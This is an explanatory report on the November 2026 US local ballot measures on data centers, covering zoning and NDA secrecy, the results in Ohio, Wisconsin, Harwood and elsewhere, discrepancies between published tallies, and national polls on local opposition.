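# The November 2026 votes against data centers and OpenAI's National Community Compact

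## Why were towns voting on data centers at all?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems and most other online services. Voters favored limits in 40 of the 41, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections. Two days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a National Community Compact, a set of voluntary promises to the places that host its future sites. OpenAI released it with a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a list of the laws it wants from federal, state and local governments.

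Many of the places that voted are small towns and townships that have no say over AI as such but do control how land is used. A data center's site usually needs a local council's approval, and in many American towns a few thousand signatures or fewer can force a public vote on that approval.

### What a large data center takes

A data center holds servers, storage, networking gear, and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest kind, a hyperscale data center, usually serves one technology company and draws a hundred megawatts (MW) or more. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

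Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city on Lake Michigan, has one of the biggest projects. The developer Vantage Data Centers planned a $15 billion campus there for OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle, with four buildings on 670 acres, a little over a square mile. Ballotpedia News (2026) put its power needs at an estimated 3.5 GW. An $8 billion proposal in Janesville, also in Wisconsin, is closer to the usual size for a large project, with 11 buildings and 800 MW.

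Water use depends mostly on how the operator cools the machines. Evaporative cooling towers constantly lose water, while closed loops reuse the same water in sealed pipes. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses closed loops. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI put the first fill at about two Olympic swimming pools per building, and expected the whole cooling system to use about as much water each year after that as four average households. The company's figures cover only cooling, not any water that power plants use to make the electricity.

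Most of the jobs come during construction. A large campus can employ thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople for a few years, but the finished buildings need only a small fraction as many workers. As a rough indication of scale, a data center in Massachusetts must cost at least $50 million and maintain at least 100 jobs in the state to qualify for a sales-tax exemption, according to Ballotpedia News' *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval* (2026).

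AI companies want so many of these sites because computing power limits their business. They need it to train new models and to run them whenever someone uses one. OpenAI describes a loop in which more computing makes better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more computing. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put the largest US technology companies' expected spending on data centers and AI at more than $800 billion for the year.

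### Who decides what

Local governments use zoning to decide what can be built on each parcel of land. A developer who wants to build on farmland normally has to ask for a rezoning, which changes the parcel's permitted uses. Cities can also annex land from a neighboring town, and they often control part of the tax package. In Wisconsin, for instance, a city can create a tax incremental district, where the extra property tax from a new development first pays for its roads, pipes and other costs.

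Each state has a utility commission that approves what electric utilities may charge and to whom. State legislatures add their own tax exemptions, which governors can sometimes suspend, as Maura Healey of Massachusetts did in June 2026 when she paused applications for the state's exemption. The federal government oversees interstate transmission lines and wholesale power sales and enforces some environmental law, but it does not zone land.

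This division matters for reading the votes, because the thing people worried about and the thing they could vote on were often different. In Augusta Township, Michigan, the residents who petitioned against a data center feared higher utility rates and a less reliable grid, as well as noise and air pollution, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. The township board has no power over rates. It does have power over the land, and so the land was what went to a vote. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney, for *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door he knocked on. (How data centers affect bills is a question of its own, and a later section takes it up.)

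States had begun to act as well. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals for a statewide moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building new projects, appeared in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later launched a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. But no state put the question to all its voters in 2026, which left the voting to cities, villages and townships. The one attempt at a statewide vote, an Ohio constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW, fell short of the 413,487 signatures it needed by July 1, according to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and its backers are now aiming for 2027.

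### From a land deal to a ballot

A project usually starts quietly. The developer looks for land near a strong power connection, options or buys it, and approaches local officials, often asking them to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal the talks. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, pieced together how this went in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 where Meta is building a $1 billion data center on 520 acres:

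- In December 2023 the city's development corporation signed an NDA with a shell company, Balloonist LLC. The agreement mentioned neither Meta nor a data center, and it barred the corporation from disclosing that the project existed.
- In July 2024 the city council voted 12-0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second shell company. In November it created a tax incremental district for the site. The agendas and minutes of both meetings left out the words "data center."
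- In February 2025, 14 months after the NDA, officials announced a "potential data center project" by a company they did not name.
- A news report identified Meta as the likely builder that April, and Meta confirmed it in December.

Meta wrote on Facebook that it was honored to have joined the community. The first reply, from a resident, was "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this."

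Secrecy of this kind is common. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs behind four of the seven major projects then pending in Wisconsin, and cited a count in Virginia of 25 out of 31. The industry says companies scouting for sites don't want competitors to know where they are going or how fast. Tricia Braun, who leads the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, said the public should hear about a proposal once staff have checked that the zoning, power, water and sewers could work and it is ready for elected officials to consider. Opponents answer that much of the decision has already been made by then. Microsoft has conceded the point in practice by announcing, as Wisconsin Public Radio reported, that it would stop using NDAs with local governments.

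Timing also matters legally, because residents who want to overturn a council's decision often have only a month or so to gather signatures. If they learn of the decision late, they may have lost their chance to vote on it.

Where residents did learn in time, the process was similar to the one in Augusta Township, where the developer Thor Equities wanted to build a data center for about $1 billion. Ann Arbor SPARK, a local economic development group, expected the project to bring millions in tax revenue to the township, the county and the school districts, as Lambert reported in *$1B Data Center Proposed Near Milan Sparks Debate* (2025). In May 2025 the planning commission advised against rezoning the site, but on July 22 the township board voted unanimously to rezone 522 acres. Residents then collected enough signatures to put the rezoning on the August 4, 2026 ballot. The unofficial count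 was 269 votes to uphold it and 2,314 to cancel it, according to Washtenaw County's *UnOfficial Election Results* (2026).

That was a referendum in the strict sense, a public vote on whether a decision officials have already made should stand. In an initiative, residents write a new rule and petition for a vote on it. In Janesville, petitioners wanted to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. They needed 3,915 signatures, and the city clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia News' *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026). A council can also refer a question to voters itself, but petitions were the main route. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures for the year as of September. Residents had forced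 31 of them, and local governments had referred seven.

The measures also differ in what they do. A ban prohibits all data centers or those above some size, often 25 MW, a limit that nearly every site meant for AI exceeds. A moratorium only delays them. In Michigan, Marengo Township's *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) stops the township from considering, permitting or approving any data center for a year, and the board can extend it by resolution. An advisory measure records what voters think but has no legal force; nine of the 38 measures in Byrne's count were advisory. Some votes concern only part of a project. The two referendums set for December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, were about bonds of up to $50 billion and $5 billion to finance a data center, and McCauley (2026) noted in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that neither was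 a direct vote on building it.

Many petitions never reached the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists several that failed by spring 2026. In Joplin, Missouri, organizers gathered about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Marana, Arizona, the clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that the city's tax incentive for a data center could not be put to a referendum.

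Saline Township, Michigan, near Augusta, is the case most directly tied to OpenAI. Related Digital is developing a $7 billion data center on 575 acres there, with backing from OpenAI and Oracle. A consent judgment, which is a court-approved settlement between the developer and the township, allows the project. In January 2026 the board rezoned the land to industrial use, believing the court had ordered it to, and reversed itself two weeks later. The project could still go ahead under the settlement, but ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported that the reversal left opponents without a rezoning to challenge by referendum. The two townships are in the same county and faced large data centers within months of each other, but only Augusta got to vote.

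### How the opposition grew

Some of the resistance began before the ballot campaigns. Mahoney traces much of it to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a data center of Elon Musk's company xAI and the lack of public oversight. The resistance spread widely during 2025. Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells reports on local opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all the earlier quarters since 2023 combined. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the firm's total for all of 2025 as $156 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. According to the firm's figures in Fortune (2026), the number of active opposition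 groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months.

Data Center Watch's figure fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These totals include both canceled projects and delayed ones, which may still get built.

Two other trackers count only projects that stopped. Heatmap News found that at least $260 billion of data center investment was canceled after sustained local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it between July and September. For those same three months, the climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). It estimated their value at $64 billion, much less than Heatmap's figure for the period. Local governments formally denied seven of the projects,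 zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

The trackers' dollar figures differ by a factor of two, which is a reason not to rely on any single one. Heatmap estimates that only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to invest. The sums also cover several years of planned spending, so they should not be subtracted from the $800 billion that companies expected to spend in 2026. Both trackers show that cancellations in the third quarter, before the November votes, were well above the 2025 level.

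Four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion data center, and two in Independence lost theirs after backing a tax break, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). In Augusta Township, opponents also began collecting signatures to recall the board members.

Voters in six places decided data center measures before November 3, and all six chose limits. Port Washington, the first of the larger places to vote, approved an initiative in April by 2,710 to 1,371 that requires a public vote before the city creates any tax incremental district above $10 million. In Monterey Park, California, a city of about 62,000 near Los Angeles, the council imposed a moratorium in January, and the developer HMC Capital withdrew its plan for a 250,000-square-foot data center in April, The Real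 Deal (2026) reported. The council still put a permanent ban on the June 2 ballot. It passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to the official result in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, and only another citywide vote can undo it. Augusta Township and Wrightstown, Wisconsin, voted for limits in August. In Wrightstown, an overwhelming majority voted no when the village board asked whether to support large data centers, NBC 26 reported. The other two places were the New Hampshire towns of Canterbury and Nottingham.

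OpenAI was one of the biggest data center builders. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a program in which it and partners such as Oracle and SB Energy build data centers for OpenAI's use. The program aimed to secure 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. OpenAI had passed that mark by late April 2026, adding more than 3 GW in 90 days, and was evaluating more US sites. Secured capacity can still be years from running, and the campus in Port Washington was under construction when that city voted. By then, the project had led to arrests at a council meeting and a campaign to recall the mayor. In the same month as the vote, OpenAI launched a community engagement program, which made its first donation to the education foundation that serves Port Washington's schools.

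## What did voters decide on November 3, 2026?

Of the 41 measures, some would ban data centers, others would allow one, and a few covered any large development. Ballotpedia sorted them by which side gained from the outcome. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or recorded opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have allowed data centers or recorded support. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed limit. The table follows Bonatesta's breakdown.

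| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Ban large data centers only, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Halt data center development for six months | 3 | Maine 3 | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules to unincorporated land | 2 | Ohio 2 | Approved |
| Require a public vote on large developments | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Approved |
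| Require financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio 1 | Approved |
| Record opposition (advisory) | 2 | Illinois 2 | Approved |
| Record support (advisory) | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Rezone land so that a data center could go there | 4 | Ohio 4 | Defeated |
| Add data centers to the approved uses of an area | 1 | Nevada 1 | Defeated |
| Uphold a village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio 1 | Defeated |
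| Require a review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota 1 | Defeated |

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Illinois had seven, Maine four and Kansas three, and the other six states had one each. Nine of the measures were advisory, seven of them in Illinois. The other 32 were binding, and voters sided with limits in 31 of them.

A yes vote opposed data centers in some places and supported them in others. Opponents had to vote yes on a ban in Trenton, Ohio, but no on the rezonings in Wilmington, an hour's drive away. Nationwide, voters said yes 27 times and no 14 times, so a habit of voting no on unfamiliar questions can't explain the results.

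Only five places banned data centers outright. Some partial bans have only narrow exceptions, while others allow any data center below a certain size, though a 25 MW limit works almost like a full ban for AI sites. The Maine moratoriums expire after six months, the advisory votes don't block any construction, and one of the Ohio measures allows a data center under financial conditions. Some accounts made the outcome sound more drastic than it was. Mahoney, for example, wrote that voters in every state except North Dakota had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

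### Ohio's 21 measures

*Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) ranked the state fifth in the country by number of data center projects. More than 200 data centers were operating there, and companies planned to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure in the state by 2030. Ohio was also one of the states most resistant to data centers, and many of its local governments had paused new projects before the vote.

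The 21 measures were spread over 18 communities. The failed statewide petition probably helps to explain why there were so many. Conserve Ohio, the group behind it, had only 76,626 signatures in its database in June, less than a fifth of what it needed, according to *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). But the text was there for anyone to copy, and a local petition takes far fewer signatures. Nine communities passed initiatives modeled on the statewide proposal, with its 25 MW limit, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. (Ballotpedia has eight partial bans in Ohio, so the two counts evidently sort at least one measure differently.)

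Campaigners often had a particular project in mind:

- In Trenton, in the southwest of the state, a ban passed by 80% to 20%. Organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon Web Services campus. It probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby.
- Sunbury, north of Columbus, banned data centers that use 25 MW or more. The target was another possible Amazon project, whose fate was unclear on election night.
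- Upper Sandusky has fewer than 7,000 residents. In June the company Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas plant there, which would sell its power directly to a data center on the neighboring 100 acres. Press reports put the data center at nearly $1 billion. Smartland said it would not build, own or run it, so residents were voting on a project without knowing who would operate it.
- In Piqua, voters banned data centers within the city limits by two to one. On the same day they voted three commissioners out of office, the mayor and vice-mayor among them, because the three had approved a Meta project in November 2025.

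Monroe and Sprigg townships in Adams County voted on zoning meant to preserve farmland. Under the new rules, a developer can build a data center on unincorporated land only where the zoning allows it. The measures don't ban data centers but leave the decision to local officials, and that decision could be disputed later.

**Grove City**, a suburb of Columbus, passed a much broader measure. Issue 28 amends the city charter to require a citywide vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. It also sets enforceable standards for a development's impact on the community.

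The developer Headwaters wants to build a campus of at least six server warehouses in Grove City. Before the election, "Protect Grove City" signs stood across from the site, Geniusz (2026) reported for the public radio station WOSU in *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development*. Opponents of Issue 28 argued that the amendment could hold back growth unrelated to data centers. After the vote, Geniusz still described the amendment as designed to thwart data centers in *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments* (2026).

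The opponents have a point about the 50-acre threshold. A project needs to cross only one of the three thresholds, and a warehouse park or a big housing development can cover 50 acres without using much power or water. The AI campuses in Port Washington, Saline Township and Augusta Township were all planned for more than 500 acres. A much higher threshold would have covered sites like those and exempted most other building. But a smaller site, such as the one in Upper Sandusky, could then have fallen below the acreage limit, though probably not the power limit.

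**Perry.** More than 87% of voters in this Lake County village, east of Cleveland, approved Issue 16, a wider margin than any of the bans above received. The measure requires developers of hyperscale data centers who ask for certain tax incentives to provide a financial guarantee first, but it doesn't ban anything. The Highland County Press describes the guarantee as a bond that works somewhat like an insurance policy. It backs the developer's promise of a certain amount of tax revenue for the village. According to Rogelberg, developers who want the tax breaks must also accept noise limits.

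The measure addresses a weakness in these deals. A village gives up tax revenue at the start in return for a larger sum later, and it has little recourse if the developer scales down the project or leaves. But the bond requirement comes with the tax break, so a developer willing to forgo the break could apparently build without posting a bond.

The four Wilmington measures all concerned the same proposed $6 billion data center. The city had rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial for the project, and each parcel had its own ballot question. About 80% of voters rejected all four.

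Opponents of the rezoning initiated the vote, according to Ballotpedia's record from the spring, although the Highland County Press describes it as city leaders asking residents to approve the rezoning. Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development petitioned to overturn the rezoning and filed 1,529 signatures on March 20. They needed 1,122 valid ones, equal to 35% of the voters who took part in the last election for governor. That percentage is high, but in a small city a few dozen volunteers can collect enough signatures in a few weeks.

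**Ashville.** By Bonatesta's account, voters in this village refused to uphold Resolution 06-2026, a summary of terms to guide the village's negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX. Rogelberg described the vote as blocking entirely a campus that was already under construction. Rejecting the summary takes away the agreed basis for the talks and may well make the project harder to finish, but it is not in itself an order to stop building.

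### Janesville, Boulder City and the votes elsewhere

The Janesville initiative passed with 62.82% of the vote, according to unofficial Rock County results in Schulz (2026), *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*. It had qualified for the ballot with 12 signatures to spare. The $8 billion data center that prompted it was no longer going ahead by the time of the vote, but the initiative still matters because it covers the site, a former General Motors plant and the adjoining JATCO land. The city now needs voters' approval before it can lease, sell or transfer the undeveloped land, or approve building on it, if the project would cost more than $450 million.

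Cathy Erdman campaigned for the measure with two community groups, Southside Now Janesville and Janesville for Responsible Development. She said it would make the city more accountable for its development decisions. Many residents felt the city had been slow to respond to their concerns about the data center.

Business groups campaigned against it, arguing that a compulsory referendum would make it even harder to find a developer for the site. The site is a brownfield, former industrial land that may be contaminated, and cleaning it up will cost about $30 million. After the vote, the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce said the requirement "introduces another level of uncertainty" that could send investment elsewhere. The association and other business groups had also sued Port Washington to block its measure on tax districts.

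This is a reasonable worry for a site that has stood empty for so long. A developer might spend years on plans and then lose the project in one vote. Still, $450 million is a high threshold, and most housing, shops and ordinary factories would fall below it. How much the rule hurts Janesville therefore depends largely on whether the city hopes to attract a very large plant. Grove City's 50-acre threshold is likely to cover many more projects that aren't data centers.

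Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, rejected Question 1, which would have added data centers to the approved uses of the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area, a tract of desert outside the town. Ballotpedia's first list of the year's data center measures had five entries, and this was the only one it classed as allowing development. Boulder City officials put the question on the ballot before changing the city's rules, whereas Wilmington's council rezoned first and then faced a petition. The defeat in Boulder City keeps data centers off the list of permitted uses for that land and does not cancel any approval.

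California's only data center vote on November 3 was in Alhambra, next to Monterey Park, which had banned data centers in June. About 82% of Alhambra's voters approved a ban, Measure DB. In Edgewater, Florida, about 77% backed a charter amendment that bars the city from approving a new data center and bars anyone from building, expanding or operating one. Both figures come from *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026).

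All of the Illinois votes were advisory. In Joliet, a city southwest of Chicago, nearly 80% of voters said no when asked whether the city council should approve the construction of data centers for AI, according to the county clerk's figures in Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. Four townships across the river from St. Louis (Chouteau, Granite City, Nameoki and Venice) asked residents whether they supported future data center development. In Chouteau, 83.27% voted no, as did at least 74% in each of the others.

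### Harwood, the exception

Harwood is a town of about 940 people, ten miles from Fargo, North Dakota. In September 2025 its city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland to light industrial use, which allowed the Texas company Applied Digital to build a multibillion-dollar data center. Residents had raised much the same concerns as people elsewhere, including noise, water, electricity bills and the loss of the town's character. Y94's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026) reported that construction was well under way a year after the rezoning.

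A residents' group, Voices of Harwood, then pushed for a change to the city's charter. Before the city could approve a large industrial project, it would have to do several things:

- have an outside expert check the project's technical claims;
- publish more of what it knew about the project;
- hear from residents at a public hearing;
- explain its decision in writing, with "substantial" evidence behind it.

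Voters rejected the amendment 325 to 105, or about 76% to 24%, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

That headline, like several others, overstates what the vote decided. The amendment would not have banned future data centers or applied to Applied Digital's existing project, which would have gone ahead whichever side won. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the amendment but objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers.

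Voices of Harwood blames the amendment's failure on the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). That may be right, but Janesville's measure passed despite organized opposition that included billboards. The amendment's content doesn't explain much either, because the review and hearing it would have required are a lighter burden on a developer than the citywide votes that Grove City and Janesville now require.

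Timing is a more plausible difference. Harwood's council had made the main decision more than a year earlier and the data center was under construction, leaving only a rule about hypothetical later projects to decide. But timing can't fully explain the result, because Janesville's project was also no longer under consideration. Any explanation is partly a guess, since it rests on 430 votes in one small town.

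### Why the published tallies differ

Ballotpedia's figure of 40 out of 41 covers November 3 only. All six places that voted earlier in the year also chose limits, bringing the 2026 total through November 3 to 46 out of 47. Other outlets gave different totals. Curi's Axios article *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (2026) gave a count of 43 to 1, with an average of 75% for restrictions. Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026) gave 45 measures with one exception. Three days earlier, Rogelberg had used the figure of 41.

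Neither 44 nor 45 matches Ballotpedia's list, with or without the six earlier votes, probably because there is no official national list of local ballot questions and whoever compiles one has to decide what to include. Montminy's tracker, built for the polling firm Redbud Consulting, includes questions that are themselves about data centers and voter-approval requirements that campaigners wrote to stop one. A count based only on ballot wording might leave out Janesville, where the rule covers any expensive development, while a looser count might add a zoning question that mentions data centers in passing. These choices change the total by a few measures, but every version has a single exception.

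Other errors in the coverage are more misleading. According to the subheading of Schulz's article, 41 measures passed, but voters passed 27. CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), wrote that all 41 would restrict construction, but 13 of them would do the opposite.

These totals count measures, not places or votes. Four of Ballotpedia's 40 results concern a single project in Wilmington, so the 41 measures cover at most 38 places. Harwood's measure, with 430 votes, counts as much as a city's.

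Axios reported an average of 75% for restrictions, while Mahoney reported that 77% of voters had rejected data center development. Montminy's tracker offers two common ways to calculate such a figure. One takes the median of the percentages, so a village counts as much as a city. The other adds up all the votes, so larger places count more. Mahoney's wording suggests the second method. Both methods combine answers to very different questions, from a total ban to a bond requirement, so the result is a limited measure of opinion.

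The November 3 vote shares given here are unofficial. Most come from counts that election offices or the press published within a week of the vote, before certification. Rogelberg's Ohio figures date from election night, before the city of Oregon, Ohio, had reported. By November 9 the press had results from all 18 Ohio communities, and each had voted for limits. The shares in Alhambra and Boulder City could still change the most, because California and Nevada count mail ballots for days after an election. Maine's secretary of state doesn't report results for local questions, so those counts have to come from each town.

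Late ballots are unlikely to have changed the result of any contest with published vote shares. The closest was in Janesville, where the measure led by more than 25 percentage points.

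## What do the results show about public opinion?

Much of the press treated November 3 as a disaster for the AI industry, but the articles were about different results. CNBC, as quoted by Political Wire, wrote that the data center boom had "hit a roadblock", referring to the ballot measures. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also meant the measures. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) was mostly about members of Congress who lost their seats, while Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, counted both candidates and measures. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, used the word "wipeout" to describe the Republicans' losses rather than the industry's.

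The industry lost the local votes almost everywhere, so "wipeout" is a fair word for them. Showing that candidates lost their seats because of data centers is much harder.

### How wide the margins were

In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures on November 3, six more than Ballotpedia. Most of the difference is in Maine, where Lundry's tracker lists seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia lists three. The side that wanted limits won 46 of the 47. It took about 77% of the vote in the median contest and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes overall.

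Support for limits varied with the kind of question, by Lundry's figures:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conditions on a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory question | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
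| Rule about procedure or zoning | 5 | 51% |

Advisory questions drew only slightly more support for limits than outright bans did, so the advisory votes don't inflate the overall result much, even though people might cast a protest vote more freely when it has no legal force.

The procedural rules did far worse, averaging 57% even when Harwood is excluded. Lundry's explanation is that voters reject a data center they can picture but find it harder to care about a procedure. That may be right, but rules of this kind also cover other building, as in Grove City, so some people may have voted no because of the effect on warehouses or housing. Five measures are too few to tell whether Lundry is right.

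Two of these contests were closer than Janesville's. Grove City's measure passed with 55%. Sprigg Township's zoning measure passed with 53% of 627 ballots, a lead of about 40 votes that late ballots could have changed. Without zoning, Sprigg would have had no control over a developer's plans to put a data center at a former power plant there.

Majorities backed limits in places with very different politics. Wilmington, Ohio, and Morgan County, Illinois, are both in areas that Donald Trump carried easily in 2024. About 80% of Wilmington voters rejected the rezonings, and 88% of Morgan County voters backed restrictions in a countywide vote with more than 10,000 ballots. Alhambra, in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County, approved its ban by about the same margin as Wilmington. Democrats and Republicans voted much alike in the places that passed limits, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily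 told a Newsweek webinar (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

### Who got to vote

The main reason for caution is that the places that voted were self-selected. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents are numerous and organized enough to collect the signatures. Mahoney reported that citizens had started more than half of the November measures, and Byrne put the share at about four in five for the year through September. Where the signature requirement was as high as in Wilmington, a large share of the opponents had already signed a petition before anyone voted. Some places with weaker opposition probably held no vote because their petitions fell short, as one did in Joplin, Missouri, and towns content with their data centers had no reason to hold one.

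The sample is also small for a country with tens of thousands of cities, counties and townships, where well over 100 million people vote in a typical midterm. It is lopsided too, because Ohio held about half of the measures. In *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, Gearino (2026) called the state the epicenter of the movement, which is a good reason not to treat its towns as typical.

Selection is only a partial explanation, though. A petition shows that a minority cares a lot, but the majority may disagree, and organizers can misjudge their neighbors, as Harwood's did. If the typical American town were evenly split on data centers, at least a few more campaigns would probably have lost. A better check is to survey people in places that never held a vote.

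### What national polls found

Pollsters asked many times in 2026 whether people wanted a data center near them, and most of the people they asked did not. The lowest figure below comes from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst conducted the August survey and described it in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). CNBC's October figure comes from Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), and the size of the Associated Press (AP) survey comes from PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

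| Poll | Date | Who answered | Location | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May | US adults | Own community | About 70% |
| UMass | August | 1,000 adults | Own community | 65% |
| CNBC | October | US voters | Nearby | 63% |
| NBC exit poll | November 3 | People who voted | Own community | 76% |
| CBS exit poll | November 3 | People who voted | Own community | 76% |
| AP Voter Poll | Election week | About 80,000 voters | Own community | About 75% |
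| Rasmussen | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | Own community | 57% |

Opposition was highest in the three Election Day surveys, probably in part because the people who turned out leaned Democratic, and Democrats are more opposed. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were against a local data center. The UMass survey found less opposition in each group (76%, 67% and 52%). The party gap was large in both surveys, but most Republicans were still opposed.

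Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were the friendliest group CNBC looked at. About 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules. Yet only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose it.

Active support varied more between polls than opposition did. It was about one in nine in the UMass survey and 13% in CNBC's, but 35% in Rasmussen's. Rasmussen asked about "a data center" and the other two about an AI data center, which may explain some of the difference. The polls may also have differed in how easily people could choose a neutral answer.

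Public opinion seems to have become more negative during the year. Rasmussen's figure rose five points from 52% in July, though that is only slightly more than chance can produce between two polls of about a thousand people. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) described a swing from cautious optimism to a largely negative view.

People are much more likely to oppose data centers in their own town than in the country as a whole. According to Lundry, a Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Nearly all of the November measures concerned the voter's own town, township or county, so the results are good evidence that people don't want to live near a data center but much weaker evidence that Americans want fewer of them built. At the Newsweek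 webinar, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, warned against reading local opposition as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

### What people objected to

No poll covered every objection, so ranking them takes some judgment. The most useful list comes from TrueDot.ai, which asked 1,952 registered voters on October 29 what worried them about data centers. OpenAI paid for that survey, but the top worry was the same in other polls.

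1. Electricity bills. In TrueDot's survey, 23% chose higher bills and another 15% chose strain on the grid. The University of Houston found that 76% of voters in Texas thought they would pay more for power if a data center opened nearby. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, cited another poll in which rising power prices were the main reason for opposing a nearby data center.
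2. Water and other environmental harm. Only 13% chose water use from TrueDot's list. But when the UMass researchers let people explain their opposition in their own words, 28% brought up the environment, and one feared that a data center would drain the region's water reserves.
3. AI and the companies behind it. TrueDot found 15% who worried most about harms from AI. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, some people wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance or to collect more of their personal data.
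4. Noise and the loss of land. About 15% in the UMass survey mentioned their quality of life, including noise and the look of the buildings. In Hilliard, Ohio, Amazon Web Services broke ground next to a park and close to an elementary school. One mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she could now hear the highway from her house, and another missed seeing deer in the trees and farmland by the park.
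5. Tax breaks. An organizer in El Paso said rural Texans had noticed that the people closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centers, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The research group Good Jobs First projects that Texas's sales tax exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion.
6. Few permanent jobs. Brookings listed job creation among the concerns that both parties' voters share, and people in Buchanan's focus groups described "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works."

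It's hard to place secrecy on the list because the polls didn't ask about nondisclosure agreements. The closest they came was another TrueDot question, which asked what had affected people's votes. 28% said "politicians aren't listening", more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. That answer covers much more than secret land deals, but it matches the complaints in Beaver Dam and Janesville. Secrecy might well have ranked near the top if the polls had asked about it directly.

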